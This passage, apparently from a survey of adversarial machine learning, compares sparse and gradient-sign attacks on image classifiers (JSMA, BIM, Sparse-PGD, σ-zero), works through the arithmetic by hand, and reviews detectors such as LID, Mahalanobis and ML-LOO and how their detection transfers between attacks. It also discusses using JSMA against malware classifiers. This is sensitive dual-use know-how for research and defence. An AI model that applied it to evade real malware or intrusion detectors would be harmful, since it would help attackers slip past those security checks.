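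Combey and colleagues addressed a different fault, which is that the logit version gives equal weight to every class other than the target. Suppose the classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.5, the second 0.49, the third 0.01 and the rest practically zero, and the attacker wants the second. Lowering the logits of the classes near zero has almost no effect, but the sum bᵢ counts them fully. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 1 and the first class's by 3, and lowers the logits of the classes near zero by 10 in total, then bᵢ is 3 − 10 = −7 and the original map gives the pixel a score of 1 × 7 = 7. But brightening it would lower the target's probability, because the first class gains more than the target does.

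Weighted JSMA multiplies each other class's derivative by that class's current probability before adding them up. The justification is the derivative of the target's log-probability. With Z for the logits and F for the softmax outputs, it is

∂log F_t/∂xᵢ = (1 − F_t) · ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ − Σ F_k · ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ

where the sum runs over every class k except t. If the target's logit rises and the weighted sum is negative, the target's probability must rise, at least for a small change. The original conditions don't guarantee that. In the example, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the new map rejects the pixel.

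Taylor JSMA uses the same weights and also multiplies each pixel's derivatives by how much the pixel can still brighten. A pixel at 0.95 can increase by only 0.05 but still counts as one changed pixel, so a darker pixel with similar derivatives is a better choice.

Combey and colleagues compared the three targeted attacks on test images, with the same maximum number of rounds on both datasets:

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST values changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
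| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

The averages include only successful attempts. The images on which only the new attacks succeeded were probably harder and needed more changes, so the table may understate the improvement. On 1,000 MNIST images attacked one at a time, Weighted JSMA was 1.28 times as fast as JSMA and Taylor JSMA was 1.41 times as fast, mostly because they needed fewer rounds.

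Neither variant matched the L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner, which repeatedly runs an L2 attack and freezes the pixels that contribute least. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 99.89% of the time and changed 25.0 values on average. But it took more than an hour and a half per image for all nine targets, while the two variants took about 100 seconds.

### The sparse attacks in current use

JSMA has dropped out of recent comparisons of attacks that limit L0. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) still included it, and also introduced PGD₀, which takes a PGD step and then keeps only the permitted number of changed pixels. Two of the main papers since then leave JSMA out and compare their methods with newer attacks.

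All these methods face the difficulty that an L0 limit doesn't define a convex region. If two images each differ from the original in one pixel, but not the same pixel, the image halfway between them differs in two. An attack therefore can't move gradually from one set of pixels to another without breaking the limit. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) addresses this by splitting the change into two parts. The first is the amount each pixel would change, which the attack updates with the same sign step as BIM. The second is a mask that determines which pixels may change at all. The attack gives each pixel a continuous score, adjusts the scores by following the gradient, and includes only the highest-scoring pixels in the mask. If the mask stays the same for three rounds without success, the attack restarts the scores at random. Unlike JSMA, it can therefore abandon a pixel it chose earlier.

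Sparse-PGD cut an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.9% to zero by changing at most 20 pixels per image. Zhong and Liu also combined it with Sparse-RS, a random search that doesn't use gradients, into a test called Sparse-AutoAttack. One classifier trained against PGD₀ kept 61.1% accuracy when tested with PGD₀, but only 4.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack.

Sparse-PGD needs a pixel limit in advance. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, search for the smallest number of changed values instead. Counting changes gives no useful gradient, so they replace the count with a smooth approximation, in which a change of δᵢ contributes

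δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

When σ is 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack simultaneously lowers the total of these values and the classifier's margin for the correct class. After each step, it resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the classifier misclassifies the image and falls otherwise.

On an undefended ImageNet classifier, σ-zero changed a median of 5 values and took about 1.2 seconds per image. Its closest rival changed 7, took about 232 seconds and had to start from an image that the classifier already mislabelled. Cinà and colleagues also tested σ-zero with a fixed limit on the number of changes, and it beat Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and PGD₀ in 17 of 18 tests. They count each colour channel separately, while Zhong and Liu count a pixel once. σ-zero also did best among the L0 attacks in *AttackBench* (2024), a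 comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, though Cinà led that project as well.

Newer work builds on this generation of attacks. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses another smooth version of the L0 count to limit how many single values, whole pixels or groups of pixels change. *USAD* (2026), a study of adversarial-example detectors, uses Sparse-PGD for its L0 tests, with limits from 10 to 100 pixels.

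### Why JSMA persists in malware and network studies

Combey and colleagues attribute JSMA's spread into cybersecurity, including intrusion detection, to its simplicity and speed. JSMA also suits the field's data because it changes fewer features. Papernot and colleagues had already argued that this would help with inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter than images.

Many malware classifiers use discrete features, such as which system functions a program calls. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) point out that a small change means little for such features. Replacing a call that writes a file with one that reads a file is not like slightly darkening a pixel. A feature that records only whether a program makes a certain call must be 0 or 1, so BIM's change of a few hundredths produces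 a value that no program could have. JSMA with θ set to 1 switches the feature on, which at least corresponds to something the attacker could try. The version of JSMA that only increases features also has an advantage, because adding a call or a piece of text is often less likely to break a program than removing one.

Changing a list of features to fool a classifier doesn't by itself produce working malware. Rosenberg and colleagues stress that the altered file must keep its malicious function, and an altered network packet must remain valid. Adding text to the end of a program file is simple, while adding function calls takes special tools. JSMA's saliency map doesn't account for these differences in difficulty, so the attacker has to restrict the search to features that can really change, then build the file and check that it runs. A low L0 size, meaning few changed features, helps a person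 still recognise the digit in an altered image, but it is little evidence that altered malware still does its damage.

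## Both attacks on the same input

A linear classifier with four input pixels and two classes is small enough to attack by hand. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant bias. Suppose the target class has weights (3, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and no bias, and the true class has weights (−3, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and a bias of 2. The input is (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

The target's logit is 0.6 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.35, and the true class's logit is −0.35 + 2 = 1.65. The target's lead, its logit minus the true class's, is −1.3, so the classifier labels the input correctly. An attack succeeds once it raises the lead above zero. Brightening a pixel raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount, so the gradient of the lead is twice the target's weights, or (6, −1, 1, −1).

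BIM starts from the gradient of the loss on the true class. With two classes, this is the gradient of the lead multiplied by the target's softmax output, which is 0.214 at the start. The result is (1.28, −0.21, 0.21, −0.21), which the sign function turns into (+1, −1, +1, −1). A step of 0.05 raises the lead by 0.05 × (6 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.45. The lead goes from −1.3 to −0.85, then −0.40, then +0.05, so the label flips on the third step. By then all four pixels have changed by 0.15, though the first accounts for two-thirds of the increase in the lead.

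One-pixel JSMA scores each pixel by its effect on both logits. Brightening the first pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 3 and lowers the true class's at the same rate, so its score is 3 × 3 = 9. The third pixel scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second and fourth score zero because brightening them would favour the true class. With θ at 0.25, the attack brightens the first pixel to 0.45, which raises the target's lead by 1.5 to +0.2, and stops after one round. The two-pixel version that Papernot and colleagues used on digits would also brighten the third pixel and reach +0.45, though the second change is unnecessary.

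Both attacks can also go further. BIM can keep stepping until it reaches an ε of 0.4, and JSMA can use a θ of 1, which takes the first pixel all the way to white:

| Attack | Final image | Target's lead | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIM, stopped at the flip | (0.35, 0.35, 0.65, 0.35) | +0.05 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.25 | (0.45, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | +0.20 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
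| BIM, continued to ε = 0.4 | (0.6, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | +2.30 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| JSMA, θ = 1 | (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | +3.50 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When BIM stops at the flip, the classifier gives the target a probability of only 51%. At ε = 0.4 that probability is 91%.

### What each attack gains

The same arithmetic works for any number of pixels. Let g be the gradient of the lead, with n entries. If no pixel runs into 0 or 1, BIM's total gain is

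ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

and an attack that changes k pixels by θ each can gain at most

θ · (the sum of the k largest |gᵢ|)

In the example, BIM gained 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and JSMA gained 0.25 × 6 = 1.5.

BIM's formula is one case of a general result. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for small changes, the best attack within a size limit raises the loss by that limit times a matching measure of the gradient, called the dual norm. For an L-infinity limit, the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. For an L2 limit, it is the gradient's straight-line length, which is √39, or about 6.24, in the example. Flipping the label therefore takes a change with an L2 size of at least 1.3 / 6.24 ≈ 0.21, and JSMA's 0.25 was closer to that minimum than BIM's 0.30. For a limit on the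 sum of the absolute changes (the L1 size), the dual norm is the largest absolute entry, and the best attack puts the whole change on one pixel. L0 is not a true norm, so the result doesn't cover JSMA directly, but the L1 case shows why the largest entries matter for a sparse attack.

The two formulas are exact only for a linear classifier. For small changes they are still a good guide to real networks; in experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the linear part of the loss dominated. They are a much rougher guide to JSMA with θ at 1. JSMA may also fall short of the maximum, because the version that only brightens pixels can't use negative entries.

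### Which models and images favour each attack

The formulas give equal gains when θ times the share of the gradient held by the k largest entries equals ε. For a digit with θ at 1 and ε at 0.3, JSMA's average of 32 changed pixels, about 4% of the image, would have to hold 30% of the summed gradient. A classifier that relies heavily on a few pixels is therefore easy prey for JSMA, while one that spreads its reliance evenly suits BIM. (Training can alter this spread, which bears on whether protection against one attack carries over to the other.)

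Suppose the total of 9 in the worked example were spread evenly, so that each pixel raised the lead at a rate of 2.25, and the lead still started at −1.3. BIM would again need three steps of 0.05. But changing one pixel by 0.25 would raise the lead by only 0.56, so JSMA would have to change three pixels instead of one.

Vulnerability also depends on the image, because the loss gradient differs from one image to the next. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) compares the vulnerability of images by the size of their loss gradients, and notes that the measure of size to use depends on the type of attack. An image can rank as fragile by the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries and as fairly safe by the largest of those values.

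JSMA also depends on how far each pixel can change. Suppose the weights are the original ones, but the first pixel starts at 0.9 and the bias is raised to 6.2, so that the lead is still −1.3. JSMA can brighten the first pixel by only 0.1, which adds 0.6 to the lead. Taking the third pixel to white adds 0.5, which leaves the lead at −0.2. The other two pixels would have to get darker to raise it further, so an attack that only brightens pixels fails. After two steps of BIM, the first pixel is white and the lead is −0.40. The other three pixels then add a total of 0.15 per step, and the label flips on the fifth step. Handwritten digits have black backgrounds, so JSMA has many pixels that it can brighten over the full range.

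BIM's gain at a fixed ε grows roughly as √n, where n is the number of input values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that typical weights shrink roughly as 1/√n, so the sum of n weights grows only as √n. They prove this for standard architectures before training, and their experiments show that vulnerability still grows with image size after training, unless strong regularisation holds the gradients down. Going from a 784-pixel digit to a colour photograph with 268,203 values would multiply BIM's gain by about 18, rather than by the 342 expected if the average weight stayed the same.

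By the same reasoning, an attack limited to a fixed number of pixels should weaken as images grow, because each entry shrinks. An attack limited to a fixed percentage of the pixels, as JSMA is, should scale with image size as BIM does. The prediction for a fixed number assumes that entries are similar in size and that the network is nearly linear. Trained networks can be far from meeting both assumptions, as σ-zero's median of 5 changed values on ImageNet suggests.

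### Measured sizes on real images

On MNIST, JSMA and BIM can produce changes with almost the same L2 size. Thirty-two pixels changed by at most 1 give an L2 size of at most √32, or about 5.7. BIM with an ε of 0.3 on all 784 pixels gives at most 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, and an ε of 0.2 gives at most 5.6. Feinman and colleagues, who were testing a detector, measured JSMA's average L2 size as well as those of BIM-A and BIM-B:

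| Dataset | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2.62 | 5.37 | 5.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 2.14 | 3.45 |
| SVHN | 0.83 | 6.56 | 2.96 |

On MNIST, the sizes of BIM-B's and JSMA's changes are within 8% of each other. On CIFAR-10, JSMA's changes are 1.6 times as large as BIM-B's, while on SVHN they are less than half as large. The match on MNIST is probably a coincidence, because the size of BIM-B's changes depends on the ε and the number of steps the researcher picks, whereas the size of JSMA's depends on how many pixels it takes to reach the target.

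Feinman and colleagues also compared each attack's changes with random noise of the same size, but they had no single definition of "the same size" that suited both attacks. For BIM, they scaled the noise to match the average L2 size of the changes. For JSMA, they counted the altered pixels and flipped the same number at random.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports all three sizes for BIM and JSMA, along with the classifier's confidence in the wrong label and the computing time. It used 100 images from each dataset, and the JSMA figures below are for attacks aimed at the next class in numerical order:

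| Measure | MNIST, BIM | MNIST, JSMA | CIFAR-10, BIM | CIFAR-10, JSMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels changed | 51.3% | 4.7% | 99.3% | 7.9% |
| L2 size | 4.76 | 4.33 | 0.37 | 4.95 |
| L-infinity size | 0.302 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.896 |
| Confidence | 99.6% | 74.5% | 95.3% | 43.3% |
| Seconds per image | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.4 |

On MNIST, the two attacks' changes are again nearly equal in L2 size but differ on every other measure. On CIFAR-10, BIM fooled the classifier on 92% of the images with a change of about 2 levels out of 255. JSMA still had to change dozens of pixels by most of their range, so its changes were 13 times as large as BIM's in L2 size.

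BIM changed only about half the pixels on MNIST, probably because of the black background. A pixel at 0 can't get any darker, so BIM can alter a background pixel only where brightening it raises the loss. This also keeps the measured L2 size well below the maximum of 8.4.

The gap in confidence comes largely from JSMA's stopping rule. The researchers tuned the attacks' settings to produce high confidence where they could, but JSMA stops as soon as the target class has the highest probability, which can be well under one half when there are ten classes.

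The success rates also need careful comparison, because BIM's counts any wrong label while JSMA's count only the target label. BIM succeeded on 91% of the MNIST images. JSMA succeeded on 71% when the target was the next class and 48% when it was the least likely class. In the least likely class test, however, the classifier mislabelled 60% of the images, so about one attempt in eight missed its target but still caused an error. Counting only targeted successes therefore understates how often JSMA causes errors.

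### Taking the attacks apart

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) treats attacks as sets of interchangeable parts. In its scheme, BIM keeps the sign of every entry of its loss gradient, while JSMA keeps the sign of only the largest entry of its saliency map and sets the rest to zero. A hybrid could use BIM's loss gradient to choose a single pixel, as JSMA does with its saliency map. In the four-pixel example, that hybrid would also pick the first pixel, because with two classes and opposite weights the gradient and the Jacobian contain the same information. With ten classes, the hybrid and JSMA can pick different pixels.

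Sheatsley and colleagues built 576 attacks by recombining parts in this way, including an untargeted JSMA that can either brighten or darken a pixel. On MNIST, this JSMA had to change 17% of the pixels to push the classifier's accuracy below 1%, while the best attack of the same kind needed 10%. They attribute the difference to the saliency map, since replacing or removing it almost always helped. BIM needed an ε of 0.28, compared with 0.22 for the best L-infinity attack. JSMA's way of choosing pixels therefore seems to have hurt its performance more than simplicity hurt BIM's.

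They also ranked all the attacks under each measure of perturbation size. The rankings differed between measures, most of all between L0 and L-infinity. An attack's strength under an L-infinity limit is therefore a poor guide to its strength under a limit on the number of pixels changed (L0).

Calculating the Jacobian adds to the computation JSMA needs. For an image of a digit, ten steps of BIM take ten gradients. Changing 32 pixels in pairs takes JSMA 16 rounds, each with ten rows of derivatives, for a total of 160 rows, and JSMA must also score the pairs. In the *Feature Squeezing* tests, JSMA took about 40 to 100 times as long per image as BIM, and on ImageNet it ran out of memory on a machine with 64 gigabytes.

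Some of the differences between BIM and JSMA are conventions that later variants change, such as the choice of target and the stopping rule. The number of pixels that each attack changes in a round is more basic, since it determines the kind of pattern left on the image. In their usual forms, the attacks compare as follows:

| | BIM | JSMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | Raise the loss on the correct class within a limit on each pixel | Reach a chosen class by changing few pixels |
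| Derivative used | Gradient of the loss: one entry per pixel | Jacobian: one entry per pixel and class |
| Pixels changed per round | Nearly all, by a small step α | One or two, by a large step θ |
| Target class | Optional | Required |
| Stopping rule | First misclassification (BIM-A) or a fixed number of steps (BIM-B) | Target reached, pixel cap reached or no pixels left to search |
| Cost per round | One gradient | One row of derivatives per class, plus scoring the pixels or pairs |

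## The view that one detector can catch both attacks

BIM and JSMA leave very different patterns on an image, but both have to make the network give a wrong answer. Some researchers conclude that a detector should examine the network's response rather than the pixels. In their view, any attack must move the input into a region that the network handles abnormally, so a detector that recognises the abnormal response can work regardless of which attack caused it.

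Papers that take this view differ on what makes an adversarial image abnormal. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, start from the idea that natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel combinations, and that an attack pushes an image slightly off it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, conjecture that attacks push images into unstable parts of the network's decision surface. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, rely on two differently built networks making different mistakes on the same adversarial image.

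None of this proves that every attack is detectable. An attack only has to produce a wrong label, and networks mislabel some ordinary images too. The two CIFAR-10 networks that Monteiro and colleagues used, for example, mislabel about 8% of clean test images. An adversarial example could in principle produce a response typical of the wrong class at every layer. The view is therefore an empirical claim that the attacks people use leave a common trace, and supporting it requires testing detectors on attacks they were not trained on.

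### Two networks that should agree

Monteiro and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they trained detectors on BIM and tested them on JSMA, and vice versa. They first trained two classifiers of different design for each dataset. For MNIST, they used a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, and a fully connected network. These networks labelled 97.6% and 96.6% of test images correctly. For CIFAR-10, they used VGG16 and ResNet50, both standard convolutional designs, which labelled 92.5% and 92.0% correctly.

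The detector receives the ten softmax outputs of each network, 20 numbers in total, but not the image. In an invented example, both networks give a clean image of a 3 a probability of about 0.98 for 3. After an attack on the first network, that network might give 0.50 to 8 and 0.45 to 3, while the second still gives 0.97 to 3. A support vector machine learns to separate such mismatches from clean outputs. This classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side, and the boundary can curve in this version.

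Monteiro and colleagues built a separate set of 10,000 images for each of four attacks: FGSM, BIM (which they call IGSM), JSMA and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. They built three more sets with ordinary image damage, namely blur, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. In each set, they altered about half the images. To alter an image, they picked one of the two networks at random and increased the strength of the attack until that network made a mistake. If the attack failed or the network had already mislabelled the clean image, they put the clean image in the set and labelled it "clean".

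The table gives each detector's accuracy, with MNIST first and CIFAR-10 second. Where the training and test attacks are the same, the figure comes from ten-fold cross-validation, in which the detector is trained on nine-tenths of a set and tested on the remaining tenth, ten times, with a different tenth held out each time.

| Trained on | Tested on BIM | Tested on JSMA | Tested on FGSM | Tested on DeepFool |
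| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIM | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| JSMA | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| FGSM | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.89 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.72 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.62 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.78 |
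| Gaussian blur | 0.59 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on either BIM or JSMA reaches an accuracy of 0.92 on the other attack, within 0.01 of a detector trained on that attack. On MNIST, the JSMA-trained detector matches the BIM-trained one on BIM, at 0.91. The BIM-trained detector reaches 0.87 on JSMA, compared with 0.92 for the JSMA-trained one, so it keeps about 88% of the JSMA-trained detector's margin above chance (0.37 of 0.42). Detectors trained on any of the four attacks also reach accuracies of 0.91 to 0.95 on the three kinds of damage.

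At the pixel level, salt-and-pepper noise is a random version of JSMA, since both push a limited number of pixels to extreme values. If detection depended on the pixel pattern, a detector trained on this noise should do better on JSMA than on BIM. On MNIST it does worse, scoring 0.76 on JSMA and 0.87 on BIM, and on CIFAR-10 the two scores are nearly equal. This supports the idea that a detector can respond to what happens in the networks, whatever kind of change caused it. The detector also performs far above chance on both attacks, despite having no training on gradient-based attacks.

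### Why JSMA is harder to catch on MNIST

The gap between the two directions on MNIST is too large to come from the choice of test images, since the standard error with about 10,000 images is only about 0.3 points. Part of the gap could come from variation between training runs of the networks or the detector, which Monteiro and colleagues don't report.

The BIM and JSMA sets contain the same kind of clean images, so a given detector should raise false alarms at about the same rate on both. Any difference in its accuracy must then come mainly from the attacked images. Because these make up half of each set, the difference in its catch rate is about twice the difference in accuracy. The BIM-trained detector's accuracy falls from 0.91 on BIM to 0.87 on JSMA, so its catch rate is roughly 8 percentage points lower on JSMA. The FGSM-trained detector's accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.78, so its catch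 rate is about 30 points lower.

JSMA is also the hardest MNIST test for the detectors trained on DeepFool, salt-and-pepper noise and Gaussian noise. A plausible explanation is that some JSMA images produce outputs close to those of clean images. A detector trained on JSMA images would then need a tight boundary around the clean outputs, which would also catch attacks with more extreme outputs. A detector trained on BIM could have a looser boundary and would miss some JSMA images.

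The size of the changes doesn't explain the gap. On MNIST, the mean squared change per pixel was 0.0107 for BIM and 0.0124 for JSMA, so JSMA images were slightly further from their originals. On CIFAR-10, JSMA's mean squared change was about six times BIM's, yet transfer was equal in both directions. The asymmetry therefore seems to come from this dataset or this pair of networks rather than from the attacks.

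### What these accuracies leave open

Every attack stopped at the smallest change that worked, so the BIM images resemble BIM-A and the results don't cover BIM-B. Monteiro and colleagues consider this the harder test because the images stay as close as possible to the originals. But it could be easier for a detector that relies on disagreement, because a minimal change made for one network is unlikely to fool a second network of a different design, while a larger change may fool both. If both networks confidently give the same wrong label, their 20 outputs look just like those for a clean image of that class, so the detector can't tell the two apart. An attacker who knows about both networks can aim for this result.

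The accuracies also don't show how often the detectors flagged clean images. Monteiro and colleagues report separately that detectors trained and tested on the same attack caught 92% of BIM images and 93% of JSMA images on MNIST, and 94% and 97% on CIFAR-10. Since half of each set was attacked, the accuracies imply that these detectors flagged about 8% to 11% of clean images. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, that would mean around a hundred false alarms for each attack caught. The rate could be higher in use, because all the images came from the datasets' training portions, which the two networks had been trained on, and networks usually agree more on such images than on new ones.

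Nor do the figures show whether two detectors catch the same images. If one detector catches a share a of a set of attacked images and another catches a share b, the share that both catch must satisfy

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ shared catch ≤ min(a, b)

With catch rates of 87% and 92%, the two detectors have between 79% and 87% of the images in common. If the overlap is 87%, the second detector catches everything the first does and another 5% of the images, as one would expect if both used the same signal and the second were slightly more sensitive. If the overlap is 79%, 8% of the images are caught only by the first detector and 13% only by the second. Together they then catch every image, and they probably rely partly on different signals.

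The same bound applies to the images that two detectors label correctly. On the MNIST set for JSMA, the BIM-trained and JSMA-trained detectors have accuracies of 0.87 and 0.92, so both are right on between 79% and 87% of the images. That range is compatible with either one common trace or two partly separate ones. Deciding between them would require each detector's label for each image, but Monteiro and colleagues published only the totals. Running both detectors would help a lot if the overlap were near 79%, but would add almost nothing if it were near 87%.

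### Looking for a common trace inside one network

Other detectors look for the abnormal response inside the attacked network itself, which avoids the need for a second classifier. The one proposed by Ma and colleagues uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. On a flat surface, doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by about 4, or 2². In a three-dimensional volume it multiplies the number by about 8, or 2³. The exponent gives the dimension. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

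LID = −1 / [(1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5, because nearly all of them lie close to the outer edge, as they would in a space of many dimensions. An adversarial image lies off the thin surface of natural images, so its neighbours tend to come from several parts of that surface. Its LID should therefore be higher.

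Ma and colleagues measure the distances between an image's activations, which are the numbers a layer outputs, and those of a batch of 100 clean images. From these distances they compute one LID value per layer. Logistic regression combines the values into a single score. Its training data includes images with random noise, labelled as harmless, so that the detector doesn't learn to flag every altered image.

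The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of any class. For each class c, the detector stores the average activations μ_c of the clean training images. It also stores a covariance matrix Σ, which records how activations normally vary around these averages. The score for an image with activations f(x) is

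M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The formula measures each deviation relative to the usual amount of variation. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 0.1, and the two vary independently. A deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first case and 100 in the second, whereas an ordinary distance would treat them alike. Lee and colleagues first move the image by a small sign step, as FGSM does, but in the direction that improves its score. They found that this separates normal from abnormal images better. They then compute the score at several layers and use logistic regression to weight the layers.

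*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) later tested a version of the Mahalanobis detector that ignores the classes and uses only the overall distribution of activations. This version detected adversarial examples about as well as the original. Detection therefore doesn't seem to depend on which class an attack pushes the image towards, which fits the view that different attacks leave a common trace.

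The ML-LOO detector of Yang and colleagues measures how much each pixel contributes to the network's decision by setting pixel values to zero one at a time and recording how far the probability of the predicted class falls. These contributions are more spread out in adversarial images than in clean ones, and the detector measures the spread as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. An image that the network mislabels with high confidence can look normal at the output, so the detector also measures the spread of contributions to individual neurons in the middle layers. It again combines the results with logistic regression.

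All three detectors use the network's response, but each still needs attacked images to set the weight of each layer or neuron. They are independent of the attack only if weights learned from one attack also work for others.

### Results on attacks the detectors had not seen

Ma and colleagues trained their detector on FGSM, while Yang and colleagues trained theirs on the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Yang and colleagues also retested the LID and Mahalanobis detectors. None of these tests trained on BIM and tested on JSMA or the reverse, but most of them included both as unseen attacks. The table gives ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10, with the result for a detector trained on the test attack in brackets:

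| Detector and test | Trained on | BIM | JSMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LID, Ma and colleagues | FGSM | BIM-A 0.823 (0.825); BIM-B 0.916 (0.998) | 0.899 (0.959) |
| LID, Yang and colleagues | Carlini–Wagner | 0.763 (0.812) | 0.984 (0.986) |
| Mahalanobis, Lee and colleagues | FGSM | 0.989 (0.996) | not tested |
| Mahalanobis, Yang and colleagues | Carlini–Wagner | 0.818 (0.813) | 0.957 (0.941) |
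| ML-LOO, Yang and colleagues | Carlini–Wagner | 0.879 (0.953) | 0.984 (0.981) |

The fair baseline for the BIM score of 0.879 in Yang and colleagues' tests is 0.953, the score of a detector trained on a mixed set in which ε varied at random from 1 to 8 levels out of 255. ML-LOO scored 0.999 in their main comparison when trained and tested on BIM, but that figure and the 0.879 appear to come from different sets of BIM images. A comparison detector has identical results in both experiments for every attack except BIM, where its results match those for the mixed set.

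With this correction, most of the detectors' ability carries over. ML-LOO keeps about 84% of its advantage over chance on BIM and all of it on JSMA. The Mahalanobis detector keeps all of its advantage on both attacks. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, LID keeps 99% of its advantage on BIM-A, 84% on BIM-B and 87% on JSMA. The researchers chose the number of neighbours by averaging performance over all the attacks, so these tests were not fully blind, but LID's results changed little with that choice.

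A detector can transfer well to an attack and still detect it poorly. When Yang and colleagues allowed 5% false positives, the three detectors trained on Carlini–Wagner examples caught 91% to 93% of JSMA images but only 35% to 48% of BIM images. Training on the mixed BIM set barely helped LID and the Mahalanobis detector, which then caught 36% and 45% of BIM images. Both detect low-strength BIM poorly whatever they are trained on. Training on BIM helped ML-LOO more, raising its catch rate from 48% to 77%.

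JSMA was the easier attack to catch here, but the harder one for Monteiro and colleagues' detectors on MNIST. Neither attack is harder to detect in general, and a detector's success against one is a poor guide to its success against the other.

After training on FGSM, the Mahalanobis detector scored highly on BIM across two network designs and three datasets. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.954 to 0.995, at most 0.018 below that of a detector trained on BIM. But BIM is repeated FGSM, so this transfer is much easier than one between BIM and JSMA. The results were less consistent on DeepFool, which works differently. For one network trained on house numbers, the detector's ROC-AUC on DeepFool was 0.722 after training on FGSM, compared with 0.957 after training on DeepFool itself.

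Lee and colleagues also found that how well LID detected BIM after training on FGSM depended on the dataset. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, its ROC-AUC was 0.558, close to chance, while a version trained on BIM scored 0.969. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the two scores were 0.954 and 0.963. A detector based on the network's uncertainty, which Feinman and colleagues had proposed, did even worse than LID's 0.558 in Ma and colleagues' tests. After training on FGSM, it scored 0.027 on BIM-B, so it almost always ranked adversarial images as safer than clean ones.

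Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found another weakness of LID. It no longer separated adversarial examples from clean images when the examples were made on one network and used against another. If every input that fools a network produced the abnormal response, it would not matter which network the input was made on. LID may therefore detect a side effect of optimising an image against one particular network rather than something common to all adversarial examples.

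### Perfect transfer, and what a shared trace can contain

The highest transfer scores come from medical images. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) trained detectors on the activations of networks that diagnose disease from eye scans, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Detectors trained on either FGSM or PGD reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on every other attack tested, including BIM. The researchers suggest that the attacks disturb wide areas outside the diseased tissue, which makes the activations of attacked images easy to distinguish.

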